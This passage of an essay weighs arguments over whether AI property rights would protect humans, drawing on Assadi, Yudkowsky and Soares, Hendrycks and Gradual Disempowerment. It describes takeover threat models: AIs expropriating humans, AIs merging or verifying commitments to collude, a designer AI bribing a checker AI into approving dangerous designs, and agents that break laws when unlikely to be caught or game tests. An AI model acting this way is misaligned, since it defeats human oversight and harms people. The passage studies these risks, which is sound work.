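Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* turned this reasoning into a proposal. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI laboratories simulated environments for training their models, so he has a commercial interest in continued AI development. His proposal would allow that development, although it would also make some models unprofitable to build.

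Assadi told Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026), that it makes no sense to give property to present systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus. He has in mind AIs whose goals stay consistent across situations. They could refuse work, demand wages, make contracts, and own land, shares or bonds. Humans could not own them, but could own land, data centres and the companies that build AIs. Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour, whereas Assadi's allows for a future in which humans do no useful work and live on income from their property.

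In Assadi's account, secure property is itself a focal point, and most owners would lose if people stopped expecting one another to respect it. He does not think respect for property comes from human nature. Citing the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he notes that hunter-gatherers expected a hunter to hand over his kill to the group, and that they mocked, shunned and sometimes murdered hunters who refused. If humans learned to respect large private fortunes because doing so was useful, AIs could have the same reason. But societies can settle on quite different rules when those suit the way they produce things, as hunter-gatherers did, so AIs may not settle on ours.

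An AI with property would have something to lose from a revolt. One that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own everything, but it would have to compare the paperclips it could buy safely with those it might gain from a risky war.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the civil war that might follow. Fellow feeling is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and that people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

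The arithmetic supports him in the case of Alaska. Dividing $1 trillion among the other 340 million or so Americans would give each of them a one-time payment of about $3,000. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so a loss of confidence that cut output by 1 percent would wipe out the gain in a little over three years. But AIs could gain far more relative to the size of the economy if they became able to seize human property while humans still owned most of the world. Assadi told Filan that he expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest it. Humans would then have less worth taking, so the most dangerous period may be earlier, when they still own a great deal but can no longer defend it.

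### What War Communism can show

Assadi cites the early Soviet state as evidence that mass expropriation is ruinous. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. They also hoped to abolish money. Assadi said in his interview with Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two thirds, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people.

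Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russian national income for these years and found a collapse on a similar scale. By 1921, total output was more than three fifths below its 1913 level, and farm output per head had fallen by more than half. Part of the fall came during the First World War, before the Bolsheviks took power. Output per head fell by a fifth between 1913 and 1917, then halved between 1917 and 1919.

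The civil war overlapped with War Communism, which makes it hard to say how much of that second fall came from expropriation. Markevich and Harrison blame the policy more than the fighting, because output fell fastest before the fighting peaked in 1919 and the decline was concentrated in the industries that the state had taken over. Half of large-scale industry's decline happened in 1918. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because 1918 is also the year with the worst records.

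Civil wars can do great damage even without a policy like the Bolsheviks'. According to Markevich and Harrison, output in the Confederate states fell by half during the American Civil War, and Spain's fell by more than a quarter during its own. The fall in Russia's harvests is even harder to explain, because war, bad weather and confiscation all contributed and nobody has separated their effects. Confiscation did give farmers little reason to grow more than they needed, since the state took the rest. Recovery began in 1922, after the government had allowed private trade again, but by then the war had also ended.

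Expropriation probably made the Russian collapse much worse, though nobody can say precisely how much. The collapse is weaker evidence for what Assadi needs to show. The Bolsheviks took from people who were running factories and growing food, and production fell partly because those people stopped. In the future he describes, the victims would be humans who produce nothing, so robbing them would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs that did the work. War Communism does not test this, because it spared hardly any producers who could fear being next. The collapse also did not deter the Bolsheviks, who remained in power afterwards.

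### When one AI could do without the others

Assadi says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by abandoning the present system. It would fail if a single AI became strong enough to need nobody else. Such an AI would have no other owners to frighten, and so no reason to leave human property alone.

That could happen if AIs that write better AI software set off a runaway process. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software adds to research effort, which improves the software further. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before and progress explodes, but if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows.

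Assadi thinks the chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research is perhaps even. But developers were also adding chips and data at the time, and he doubts that software research would be as productive without them. A program can discover new facts about chess by playing against itself, but it cannot learn new geography that way. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 percent. He bases this personal judgement on estimates he calls extremely noisy, and much of his case depends on it.

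If progress is gradual, he expects AIs to remain uneven for a long time, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. They would need human partners and would build up wealth under human law before they could do without human work. By then, they would have inherited a property system from humans, and they would have a lot to lose by replacing it.

AIs would also have no reason to fear being next if they could all agree to rob humans and never one another. Assadi doubts that they could. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide their strength from one another or cannot commit to future conduct. Programs that can read one another's code could solve the commitment problem, but neural networks are hard to interpret even with full access to them. Parties might instead jointly design a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one side could hide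 a flaw in it or lack the skill to notice one.

Assadi also doesn't think AIs would need to match each other in skill to respect each other's property. Amazon uses legal and management methods that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it does not take his stall. But Amazon is subject to courts, so the example is weak evidence of what it would do if it could overrule them. Assadi also argues from the history of conquest, in which he thinks total expropriation was rare.

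Having many AIs both helps and hurts Assadi's argument. Filan worried that each AI might have some small chance, say 0.5 percent, of seizing human property, and that one seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. If 100 such AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would try would be about 39 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that the other AIs might stop the offender to protect the system. He put the risk of human extinction or something comparable at 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He thought most of the remaining danger came from a single AI or a tightly coordinated group that pulled ahead very quickly.

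### Why not stop at the unproductive?

AIs could in theory agree to take property only from those who no longer produce anything. Filan called this his biggest criticism. In his example, humans are at the bottom, followed by weak, medium and strong AIs, which he and Assadi labelled A, B and C. If the A AIs still do useful work, the stronger AIs have a reason to keep them, so robbing humans would not threaten the A AIs.

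Assadi answered that the AIs will not be useful forever. Newer systems will replace them, leaving them as owners who do no work, like the humans. A rule that let the strong rob the useless would harm anyone who expected to become useless. If every AI expects this, they all have a reason to protect people living on their savings.

This argument requires AIs to keep improving, so that each generation expects a better one to replace it. Filan thought they probably would for a long time, but that improvement might stop one day, when nobody could make better use of the available matter. Assadi replied that tastes and ways of organising work would still change. The AIs best at making products for one children's fad might be useless for the next. That could keep some AIs worried about being replaced, but a general-purpose system that could learn to make the new products would have little to fear.

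The argument also works only if obsolete AIs have wealth and care what happens to it. People save for old age because they expect to go on living and wanting things after they stop working. An AI might be content for a successor with the same goals to replace it and take over its property, and it would then lose nothing by becoming obsolete. Assadi suggested that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their money, although he did not want to rest his case on this. Filan observed that a company building an AI to work would prefer one that did not want to retire.

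An AI that could keep upgrading itself would not become obsolete. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought humans would be harder to upgrade, since engineers can design AIs for easy modification, but human brains did not evolve for it. If he is right, AIs could distinguish minds that can be upgraded from minds that cannot, and expect to be safe themselves. Grace worried about this kind of sharp boundary.

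Even an AI that met all these conditions might be tempted to help rob humans. Suppose doing so would bring it 10 today, and it expects to be obsolete in ten years with savings of 100. If it values each year 95 percent as much as the year before, those savings are worth about 60 to it now. It should refuse only if taking part would raise its chance of losing them by more than about 17 percentage points. If obsolescence is thirty years away, the threshold is about 47 points. So the argument depends on how much a robbery today would influence AIs decades later. A later generation strong enough to rob this AI might do so even if humans had been spared, or might see the robbery of humans as a special case and leave it alone.

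Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Political Economy of Redistribution*, formally modeled a similar kind of mutual protection. Owners who cannot block a seizure on their own may still defend one another, because each expects to suffer later if someone like them loses out now. In a simplified example, a strong party can seize property only with the help of one of two weaker parties, who own 3 units each. It offers the first weak party 1 unit to help rob the second, so the first would have 4. But the strong party could then offer the second, who now has nothing, 1 unit to help take those 4. The first foresees this and refuses. If a new law made the first party's property untouchable, it would accept, and the second would lose everything.

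An AI sure of its own safety would likewise have no reason to defend anyone else. The most capable AIs would be the most likely to feel safe, since they could best guard their own property. Sonin (2005), in *Institutional Theory of Endless Redistribution*, found a similar problem in unequal human societies, where the rich can pay for private protection and so tend to oppose public protection of property.

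Assadi replies that the strongest AIs would still depend on weaker ones, who might strike or demand higher wages if they feared being next. Filan suggested that the strong AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on their computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first. He added that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so strong AIs that destroyed them would only have to build more. Dependence on weaker AIs is a better defence than the prospect of obsolescence, because it gives the strongest AIs a reason to hold back now. But it protects humans only if weaker AIs see what happens to humans as a warning to themselves.

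People do not seem very sensitive to such warnings. Filan pointed out that humans kill pigs, even though doing so might set a bad example for later AIs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that abler AIs are coming. He added that animals do not respect such a norm themselves. Filan guessed that even most people who work on AI risk still eat meat.

### Wages as a reason to build safer AIs

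Assadi also argues that letting AIs keep their wages would give companies a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem. A company could then recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to pay it back, so companies would make money only from AIs that wanted to help them. This argument does not depend on AIs fearing one another. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the degree of alignment as given.

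Suppose a model costs 100 to train and 100 to run, and earns 300 over its lifetime. A company that owned it would make a profit of 100. If the AI owned its wages and paid its own running costs, it would have 200 left. An aligned AI might give the company all 200 and a misaligned one nothing, so the company would need at least a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one to break even on average. Each 10 percentage point increase in that chance would be worth 20 to the company.

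Filan noted that companies already have some reason to avoid building AIs that might revolt. Assadi answered that much of the harm would fall on others. He recalled that in a Virginia legislature debate after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, somebody compared slavery to a tiger farm, which might be profitable for its owner but endanger the neighbours. Paying AIs wages would make the company's own finances reflect some of that danger.

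Filan suggested to Salib that AI rights might amount to a hidden proposal to pause AI development, since few companies would pay to build something that could leave and keep its earnings. Assadi accepted a version of this. His proposal would stop companies from building AIs only if alignment turned out to be hard, which is when he thinks they should stop. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett makes the related point that such rights would cause few problems if alignment proved easy. As a compromise, Assadi also suggested giving the developer a share of the AI's earnings. But a guaranteed share would pay the company whether or not the AI was aligned, so a larger share would weaken the company's incentive to align it.

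The incentive also rewards companies for building AIs that send them money, which is narrower than rewarding safety. Such an AI might still cheat or harm other people, and a misaligned one might pay faithfully for years because it wanted more copies of itself in use. Assadi thought it would be easy now to train a model to give its wages to its maker. Filan expected this to become harder as AIs learned to carry out long plans, and thought the more telling test would come when they could handle tasks that take people six months. A company could also escape the incentive by moving to a country where AIs had no right to wages.

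Filan's deeper objection was that if a company can train an AI to give its money away, it can probably train it to do whatever else the company wants, and then property rights add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that they would have little point if that ability were certain to last. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but thinks their values will drift as later generations change and multiply, so property would gradually replace alignment in keeping humans safe. That would only work if the AIs built up property before their values drifted. But the better companies became at training AIs to hand over their wages, the less those AIs would own, and the less they would have to lose if nobody's property were safe.

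## The case that AIs would keep law among themselves and leave humans out

AIs with a great deal to lose might protect one another's property and still take what belongs to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AIs smarter than people, argue this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt there will ever be a world of many AIs that need property law, because one AI might win outright or several might join forces. If there were, they think its laws could easily leave humans out.

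### One AI, or several acting as one

Yudkowsky and Soares think one AI might plausibly make a breakthrough, surpass its rivals and control the world, though they call this a hard question. They count any amount of machinery as one AI if it does not seriously compete with itself as it grows, such as a million copies of a program working towards the same end.

Assadi puts the chance of runaway progress at 5 to 10 percent, but part of what worries Yudkowsky and Soares does not require it. Copies of a single model could come to do most of the world's work just because customers preferred it. If those copies shared lasting goals, they would have little reason to fear that one of them would rob another.

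Rival AIs might also merge. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a costly war, two equally strong sides could each expect to get 40 percent of everything by fighting. Two such AIs could instead build a successor that gave equal weight to both their goals, hand it all their resources, and expect 50 percent each. Before the book, Yudkowsky applied the idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* to a world of 20 superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) with 20 different sets of goals. He expected them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

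Assadi told Filan that merging seemed pointless to him. He was thinking of averaging the internal numbers, or weights, of two neural networks, which he said nobody does in practice. Filan knew of research on the technique but agreed that it was not widely used. This objection doesn't apply to the argument for a joint successor, because its builders would be combining their goals to avoid the losses from competing, and they could train the new system from scratch.

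Assadi's point about treaty bots, the jointly built AIs that would enforce an agreement, is a better answer, because a party could hide a flaw in a successor too. The blog post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) concedes this in a footnote. It replies that humans manage to make treaties despite similar temptations, and that cryptography might let the parties approve a successor only if it had the promised values.

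Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), another blog post, adds two obstacles. An AI's goals may not exist as an explicit formula that could be combined with another's, and an AI might deceive others about which code it was running. Bayesian Investor still expected AIs to end up with something close to a single shared set of goals, though probably not while they were about as intelligent as people. Evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, and developers have less reason to build that skill into AIs. If so, AIs might own property for some time before they could merge, and Assadi's proposal depends on that order.

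### What AIs could check about one another

Human traders rely on courts and reputations partly because they cannot see what a partner intends. Yudkowsky and Soares think two AIs might be able to check each other's intentions by looking inside each other's minds. If their minds were too tangled to read, they might redesign themselves to be readable, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted. Humans could not join such an arrangement, because they would lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

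In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines humans asking one AI to design microscopic machines and a second AI to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker with paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants, but the checker must be able to verify the commitment. If it can, it does better by approving the designs than by reporting them. The humans can't make a competing offer because they can't verify such commitments or make verifiable ones themselves.

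Assadi was not sure that exchanging weights would give AIs any advantage over humans. Assadi thought neural networks were too opaque for this, even to themselves, and noted that scientists can scan human brains as well. Filan thought the comparison favoured AIs, because a developer can record what data an AI learned from and how it learned, and can examine each of its artificial neurons. Assadi agreed that researchers understand neural networks better than they understand brains.

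Both sides accept that today's networks are hard to read. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people have no idea what is going on inside them. The two sides disagree about whether much more capable AIs would solve the problem. An AI that could reliably read another's goals would also be much closer to being able to build AIs with whatever goals it chose, which human researchers are trying to learn to do. The post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* assumes that superhuman AIs would find a method and keep it from humans, since telling them would add one more party to share with. Humans might try to get the method from an AI that defected, but they could not tell whether it had given them the real one.

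The post's main argument, which doesn't depend on mind-reading, is that powerful parties negotiate with one another more often and in more detail than they do with weak ones. In its example, two rival industrial nations want a tribe's land, and a member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The two nations meet many times before the next meeting with the tribe. The nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in another dispute, and its rival guesses the plan and offers something better. The nations divide the land between them, although they hate each other more than they dislike the tribe.

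A commenter on the post objected that rival colonisers had fought each other, with tribes on both sides. The commenter expected AIs with partly human goals to ally around humanity, because human interests were what they had in common, and expected the other AIs to ally against them. That would help humans only if some powerful AIs were partly aligned, and the post assumes that none are.

Humans could also make it harder for AIs to collude. Bayesian Investor describes proposals by the researcher Eric Drexler to have several different systems suggest answers and others criticise them. Each system would know only what its task required and would start each task with no memory of earlier ones. Bayesian Investor gave the proposals a 50 percent chance of giving humans enough time to find a more stable solution. These measures do not combine well with property rights, though, because an AI that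 saves, invests and guards against being robbed in twenty years needs lasting memory and goals.

### Hens, ants and the ice-cream seller

If AIs could neither merge nor read each other's minds, they might need property law for the same reasons humans do. They could then agree on what each of them owned without also agreeing that most of the Earth belonged to humans, who could do little to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that robbed humans would not frighten its trading partners, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. They note that humans never respected the property of dodos, and that the few laws protecting animals reflect human values and tastes. They think AIs would much prefer property law that covered only AIs to a "joint hallucination" in which slow and stupid primates owned nearly everything.

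Animals can do quite well when humans like them. Bayesian Investor points out that cats get people to feed and pet them, and often to pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats can't stop them. AIs that were fond of humans might likewise look after them without recognizing their property rights.

Assadi borrows his answer from Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if someone could explain the job and the wage. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs would not face this barrier with them. Filan thought far abler AIs might still see much the same gap between themselves and humans. They might organise their economy in ways that no human could follow and find it laborious to explain even simple tasks.

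Assadi returned to the ice-cream seller, who takes part in the same economy as Amazon at a level he can understand, and suggested that humans might do the same in an economy run by AIs. Assadi added that both parties must have started out in the same system of property, which hens and ants never did. AIs might also have standards that people could not meet. Bayesian Investor wondered whether they would hesitate to contract with a human who had once missed a deadline by five seconds. But refusing to deal with people is different from robbing them, and Assadi's humans could survive a good deal of refusal because they live on what they own.

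Filan also thought Assadi had not answered the example of people killing pigs, which seem to understand not wanting to be killed even if they do not understand trade. When Assadi objected that animals don't respect one another's lives, Filan replied that his argument did not depend on the victims behaving well. Assadi also argued that people kill pigs because pigs are good to eat, whereas most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies, so an AI would gain very little by using the bodies too. Filan agreed, but said people need some of that other matter to stay alive.

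Filan also worried that AIs might gain some new way of cooperating that was as far beyond trade as trade is beyond ants. Humans were the first species to build a technological civilisation, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if they already had every such ability. Assadi's argument can still hold if many more such advances are possible, because AIs that had made one would worry about those that made the next. It is much weaker if only one remains, because the AIs that made it would have no successors to fear. They would spare humans only if they still depended on less capable AIs that might go on strike.

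The clearest example Filan could give of such a leap was the ability to simulate someone accurately. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, for instance to see whether a potential business partner would commit fraud in any of a thousand scenarios. But he thought humans could take part too, by letting others emulate their brains on a computer or train a model on human data. This would probably cost more than simulating an AI, which Assadi thought might be a reason not to employ humans, but not a good enough reason to cut them out when they owned so much capital.

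### Which line the AIs would draw

To exclude humans from legal protection, AIs would have to agree on who else to exclude. Assadi considers two rules that a society of many AIs might adopt. One would protect only those with superhuman skill at coordination, which would exclude weaker AIs as well as humans. The other would protect all AIs and nobody else. Assadi's point that some parties might lack the skill to inspect a treaty bot strengthens the case for the first rule, because Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of humans. But if the rule also excluded many AIs, they would have the same reason as humans to oppose it.

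Assadi argues that a rule protecting only AIs would follow just one of the countless natural ways people can divide the world, most of which never lead to war. He thinks AIs would be more likely to adopt such a rule if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs met humans suddenly. If many kinds of AI developed gradually inside firms and countries that also included humans, he would expect conflicts between mixed groups of AIs and humans. He told Filan that some people would still lose their property in wars and revolutions, and he did not rule out nationalist movements among AIs. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make the line between AIs and humans more obvious, and cites slave revolts that ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people.

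Assadi thinks today's leading models are closer to his own values than the average person is, so he does not see them as an alien culture. Filan replied that Claude, the model Assadi kept mentioning, resembles the social circle they both came from, and that they could infer little from it about Grok or Gemini. Assadi also expects AIs' values to drift, so the behavior of current models is weak evidence for either side.

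AIs could also draw a line between themselves and humans without hostility. It will often be easy to check whether someone is an AI, and the distinction may matter in practice because AIs can copy themselves and exchange records of how they were trained. This makes the boundary more convenient than most that people have fought over. Human minds running on computers would blur it, and Filan agreed with Assadi that these would have many of the same abilities as AIs, but that wouldn't help people who remained biological.

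### How much fear would be enough

An example with invented numbers can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AIs together own property worth W and humans own property worth H. Taking the humans' property would gain the AIs H but raise the chance that they later lose their own by q. Ignoring the cost of fighting and any lost trade, holding back is better for the AIs only if qW is greater than H. If humans own 10 and AIs own 90, q must be more than about 11 percentage points for the AIs to do better by holding back. If humans own 60 and AIs own 40, no value of q is high enough, because even the certainty of losing 40 would not outweigh a gain of 60.

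This assumes that the AIs would keep the stolen property even if they lost everything else. If later robbers took that too, the AIs would refrain from stealing whenever q was greater than the humans' share of all property.

| Humans' share of all property | q needed if AIs risk only what they owned before | q needed if they also risk what they stole |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | no q is enough | more than 60% |
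| 40% | more than 67% | more than 40% |
| 25% | more than 33% | more than 25% |
| 10% | more than 11% | more than 10% |
| 1% | more than 1% | more than 1% |

On either assumption, the fear of being next protects humans least when they own the most. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how unstable that situation could be by imagining a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice also make all the big decisions, by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. They say that nobody could predict when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but that the humans would end up with almost all the power.

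Assadi describes a future in which humans make no decisions for AIs and own a small share of the world, so it is much less peculiar than the city of mice. But humans own nearly everything today. Until AIs own a large share, something other than the fear of being next has to protect people, such as the AIs' need for human work or the damage a war would do.

Human resistance could do substantial damage. Assadi said that weak groups, such as insurgents, often do a lot of damage to stronger ones, and that humans could blow up things that AIs valued. Filan added that AIs with more valuable things would have more to lose, unless they also became much better at guarding them. In the illustration, if the AIs suffered damage of 4 in taking the humans' 10, the q needed to deter them would fall from 11 percent to about 7 percent. If humans owned 60, the damage would have to be more than 20 before any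 q could deter the AIs.

Each side can be read as making a claim about the size of q, which depends on how likely other AIs are to take the robbery as permission to rob anyone weaker, and how likely the AI in question is to be among the weaker ones later. If the AI puts these chances at 50 percent and 30 percent, q is 15 percent, which is enough to protect humans who own a tenth of everything. If AIs could inspect one another and see that they would only ever rob humans, the first chance might be 5 percent. Then q would be 1.5 percent, and the AI would gain by robbing humans.

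q would be larger in a society with many kinds of AI, where new ones were still overtaking the old. It would also be larger if AIs and humans both had a stake in the same firms, because it would be hard to seize such a firm without alarming its AI owners and lenders. Mixed ownership would help less if a share register showed which owners were human, since the robbers could then cancel only the humans' shares.

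The calculation treats AIs as a single owner, but the gains and the risk might fall on different AIs. An AI that expected no share of the humans' 10 would lose from any increase in q, so it would have reason to resist the robbery. The robbers would have to overpower such AIs or pay them, and offering payment would work only if those AIs had some way to trust the offer.

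## The case that competition can empty out the law without anyone breaking it

Humans could also lose out to AIs without anyone robbing them. Competition might reward AIs that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and those who gained could spend the proceeds on changing the law. Courts might enforce every contract and title deed throughout. Assadi relies on other owners' fear of being robbed next to protect human property, but that fear would do little to stop this, because there might never be a robbery to frighten them.

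### Natural selection without biology

Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this could happen even if nobody planned it. He starts from the point that natural selection does not need genes. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

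AIs seem to meet all three conditions. Firms adapt their agents to different tasks and give them different goals and limits. Developers build new models out of old ones, reuse data and training methods, and imitate successful rivals. Firms also make more copies of the agents that serve them best. An agent might spread because it is accurate or cheap, but also because it merely looks useful, or because its owner depends on it and can't easily switch it off.

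Hendrycks expects "selfish" traits to win, meaning traits that help an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job often counts. The definition would also cover a new model of tractor that displaces farmhands, so "selfish" sounds more sinister than what it describes.

Hendrycks compares a firm that tells its agent never to break the law with one that tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught when the fine would be smaller than the profit. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few illegal things. It may seldom break the law, but it will do better than the first whenever breaking the law is profitable, so he expects agents like it to take over the market.

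### How fast rule-breakers could spread

Suppose rule-breaking agents start with 1 percent of a market, and all agents reinvest what they earn. In each round, a rule-breaker ends up with 5 percent more than a law-abiding agent that started the round at the same size. The ratio of the rule-breakers' market share to the law-abiding agents' share starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round, so the shares are equal after ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. After 47 rounds, the rule-breakers still have only 9 percent of the market, and a regulator might think the problem was minor. If a round took a day, they would have half the market in about three months.

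The rule-breakers' share shrinks instead if the expected penalty exceeds 5 percent of what a law-abiding agent has at the end of the round. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if regulators catch one rule-breaker in ten each round, the fine has to exceed half of a law-abiding agent's wealth. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed five times that wealth, which is more than the offender owns and therefore more than a court can take.

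| Rule-breakers that regulators catch each round and strip of everything | Growth compared with law-abiding agents | Rounds until rule-breakers hold half the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% faster | 94 |
| 1 in 100 | about 4% faster | 119 |
| 1 in 25 | 0.8% faster | 577 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.25% slower | never |

Catching 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 25 changes who ends up with the market, so a modest improvement in enforcement matters a great deal near the threshold and hardly at all far below it.

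These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that rule-breakers keep a 5 percent advantage however common they become. That advantage might shrink if customers grew wary, or grow if rule-breakers bought off regulators. The same arithmetic can also favor good traits. If customers paid 6 percent more for agents that could prove a clean record, law-abiding agents would win.

Agents might also learn which rules to break. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who noted that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because people inclined to such behaviour hold back when they are likely to be caught. Volkswagen similarly installed software that ran its cars' engines differently during emissions tests, so the cars passed and then polluted more on the road.

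Suppose there are ten rules, breaking each gains an agent 0.5 percent a round, and regulators reliably catch breaches of eight. An agent that keeps those eight and breaks the other two gains 1 percent. Such agents would still reach half the market, but it would take them 462 rounds instead of the 94 it would take if they could break all ten. Enforcement would slow the process and favour agents that know which breaches regulators miss.

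Avoiding a rule lawfully is safer than breaking it, because it carries no penalty. Employers of human workers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, and governments have few equivalents for AI. A firm that replaces its staff with software sheds those costs without breaking the laws that imposed them, and its rivals may have to follow. Firms would then be in a race to the bottom through a gap in the law, much as governments can be when they lower their standards.

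Hendrycks's evidence that competition erodes safety comes mostly from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and played better, but even their makers could not fully explain their decisions. This shows that developers will give up a safety property for better performance, but not that agents that break the law beat agents that keep it.

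But in another of Hendrycks's examples, selection worked in users' favour because they could tell which product was better. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Users may find it harder to tell which of two agents is cheating somebody else. Hendrycks treats selection as assured once the three conditions hold, but says its strength is uncertain.

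### What Hendrycks thinks institutions can do

He thinks reciprocity won't help for long, because AIs gain from cooperating with humans only while humans have something to offer. He has more hope for regulation, and takes aviation as his model. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs before they enter service and updates its rules after accidents. Deaths in commercial aviation there fell by 95 percent in 20 years. He notes that those rules were "written in blood", and wants AI rules to come before the disasters. But AI may be harder to regulate this way. Manufacturers introduce few new aircraft designs, so inspectors have time to study each one. An AI that keeps learning after release may no longer be the system that the inspectors approved.

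Hendrycks also wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure. That would deal with the cause, but it is the hardest of his proposals to carry out because each country would gain by letting its own firms keep competing.

Hendrycks opposes giving AIs rights for the next several decades, unlike Assadi and unlike Salib and Goldstein, who want AIs to own property so that the AIs have something to lose. He worries that rights would limit humans' ability to influence which AIs spread. An owner can delete or retrain an agent that cheats, but an AI that owned itself could use its earnings to buy more computing power, and perhaps more copies of itself. The agents that earned most would then spread whether or not anybody wanted them. Salib and Goldstein would partly meet this objection, since they would not let AIs reproduce or improve themselves without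 oversight, but those limits would face the same competitive pressure as every other rule.

### When states and markets no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs are selfish or even disobedient. They argue that people influence economies and governments both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and simply by being needed. Somebody can buy coffee in a city because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and the customer has earned a wage to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and payments for labour about 60 percent, so an economy that ignored what people wanted would have few buyers and few workers.

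Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AIs do the work, money will no longer go mainly to workers. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind those that let AIs decide. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AIs to take, which would make firms even more dependent on AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise in the early years and collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages are weak evidence that workers will be needed later.

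Governments have also depended on people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Officials, police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, a check on governments that AI may weaken.

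Kulveit and colleagues offer states rich in natural resources as their main real-world example of a government that needs its citizens less. They cite 1987 work by Beblawi and Luciani on what political scientists call rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. The government of such a state does not have to tax its people much, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also use the revenue to keep powerful groups, including the army, loyal. A government that lived on taxing AI companies could be in the same position.

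Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Norway is rich in oil and democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea. Resource money may entrench whoever already holds power, and in Norway that was the voters. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a dictatorship that scares off other investment will depend more on its oil.

Oil states are an imperfect comparison for AI. Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay much of its tax, so Norway doesn't show that voters keep control when a state can do without them. Even the most oil-dependent monarchy needs people to run its wells and guard its palaces, so AI could make a government much less dependent on its people than oil has. The evidence supports the claim that some governments listen less to citizens whose money they don't need, but it can't show how far this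 would go, because no state has ever managed without people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose influence. That may be too simple, because if millions of people had just lost their jobs, the public might strike, riot or vote to restrict AI while the country still needed many people's work. The scenario therefore depends partly on whether people lose their leverage before they notice they are losing it.

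Kulveit and colleagues expect economic and political decline to reinforce each other. If the state responded to falling wages in the obvious way, by taxing AI profits and giving people the money, citizens would depend economically on a government that no longer depended on them.

### Would people who own capital keep their share?

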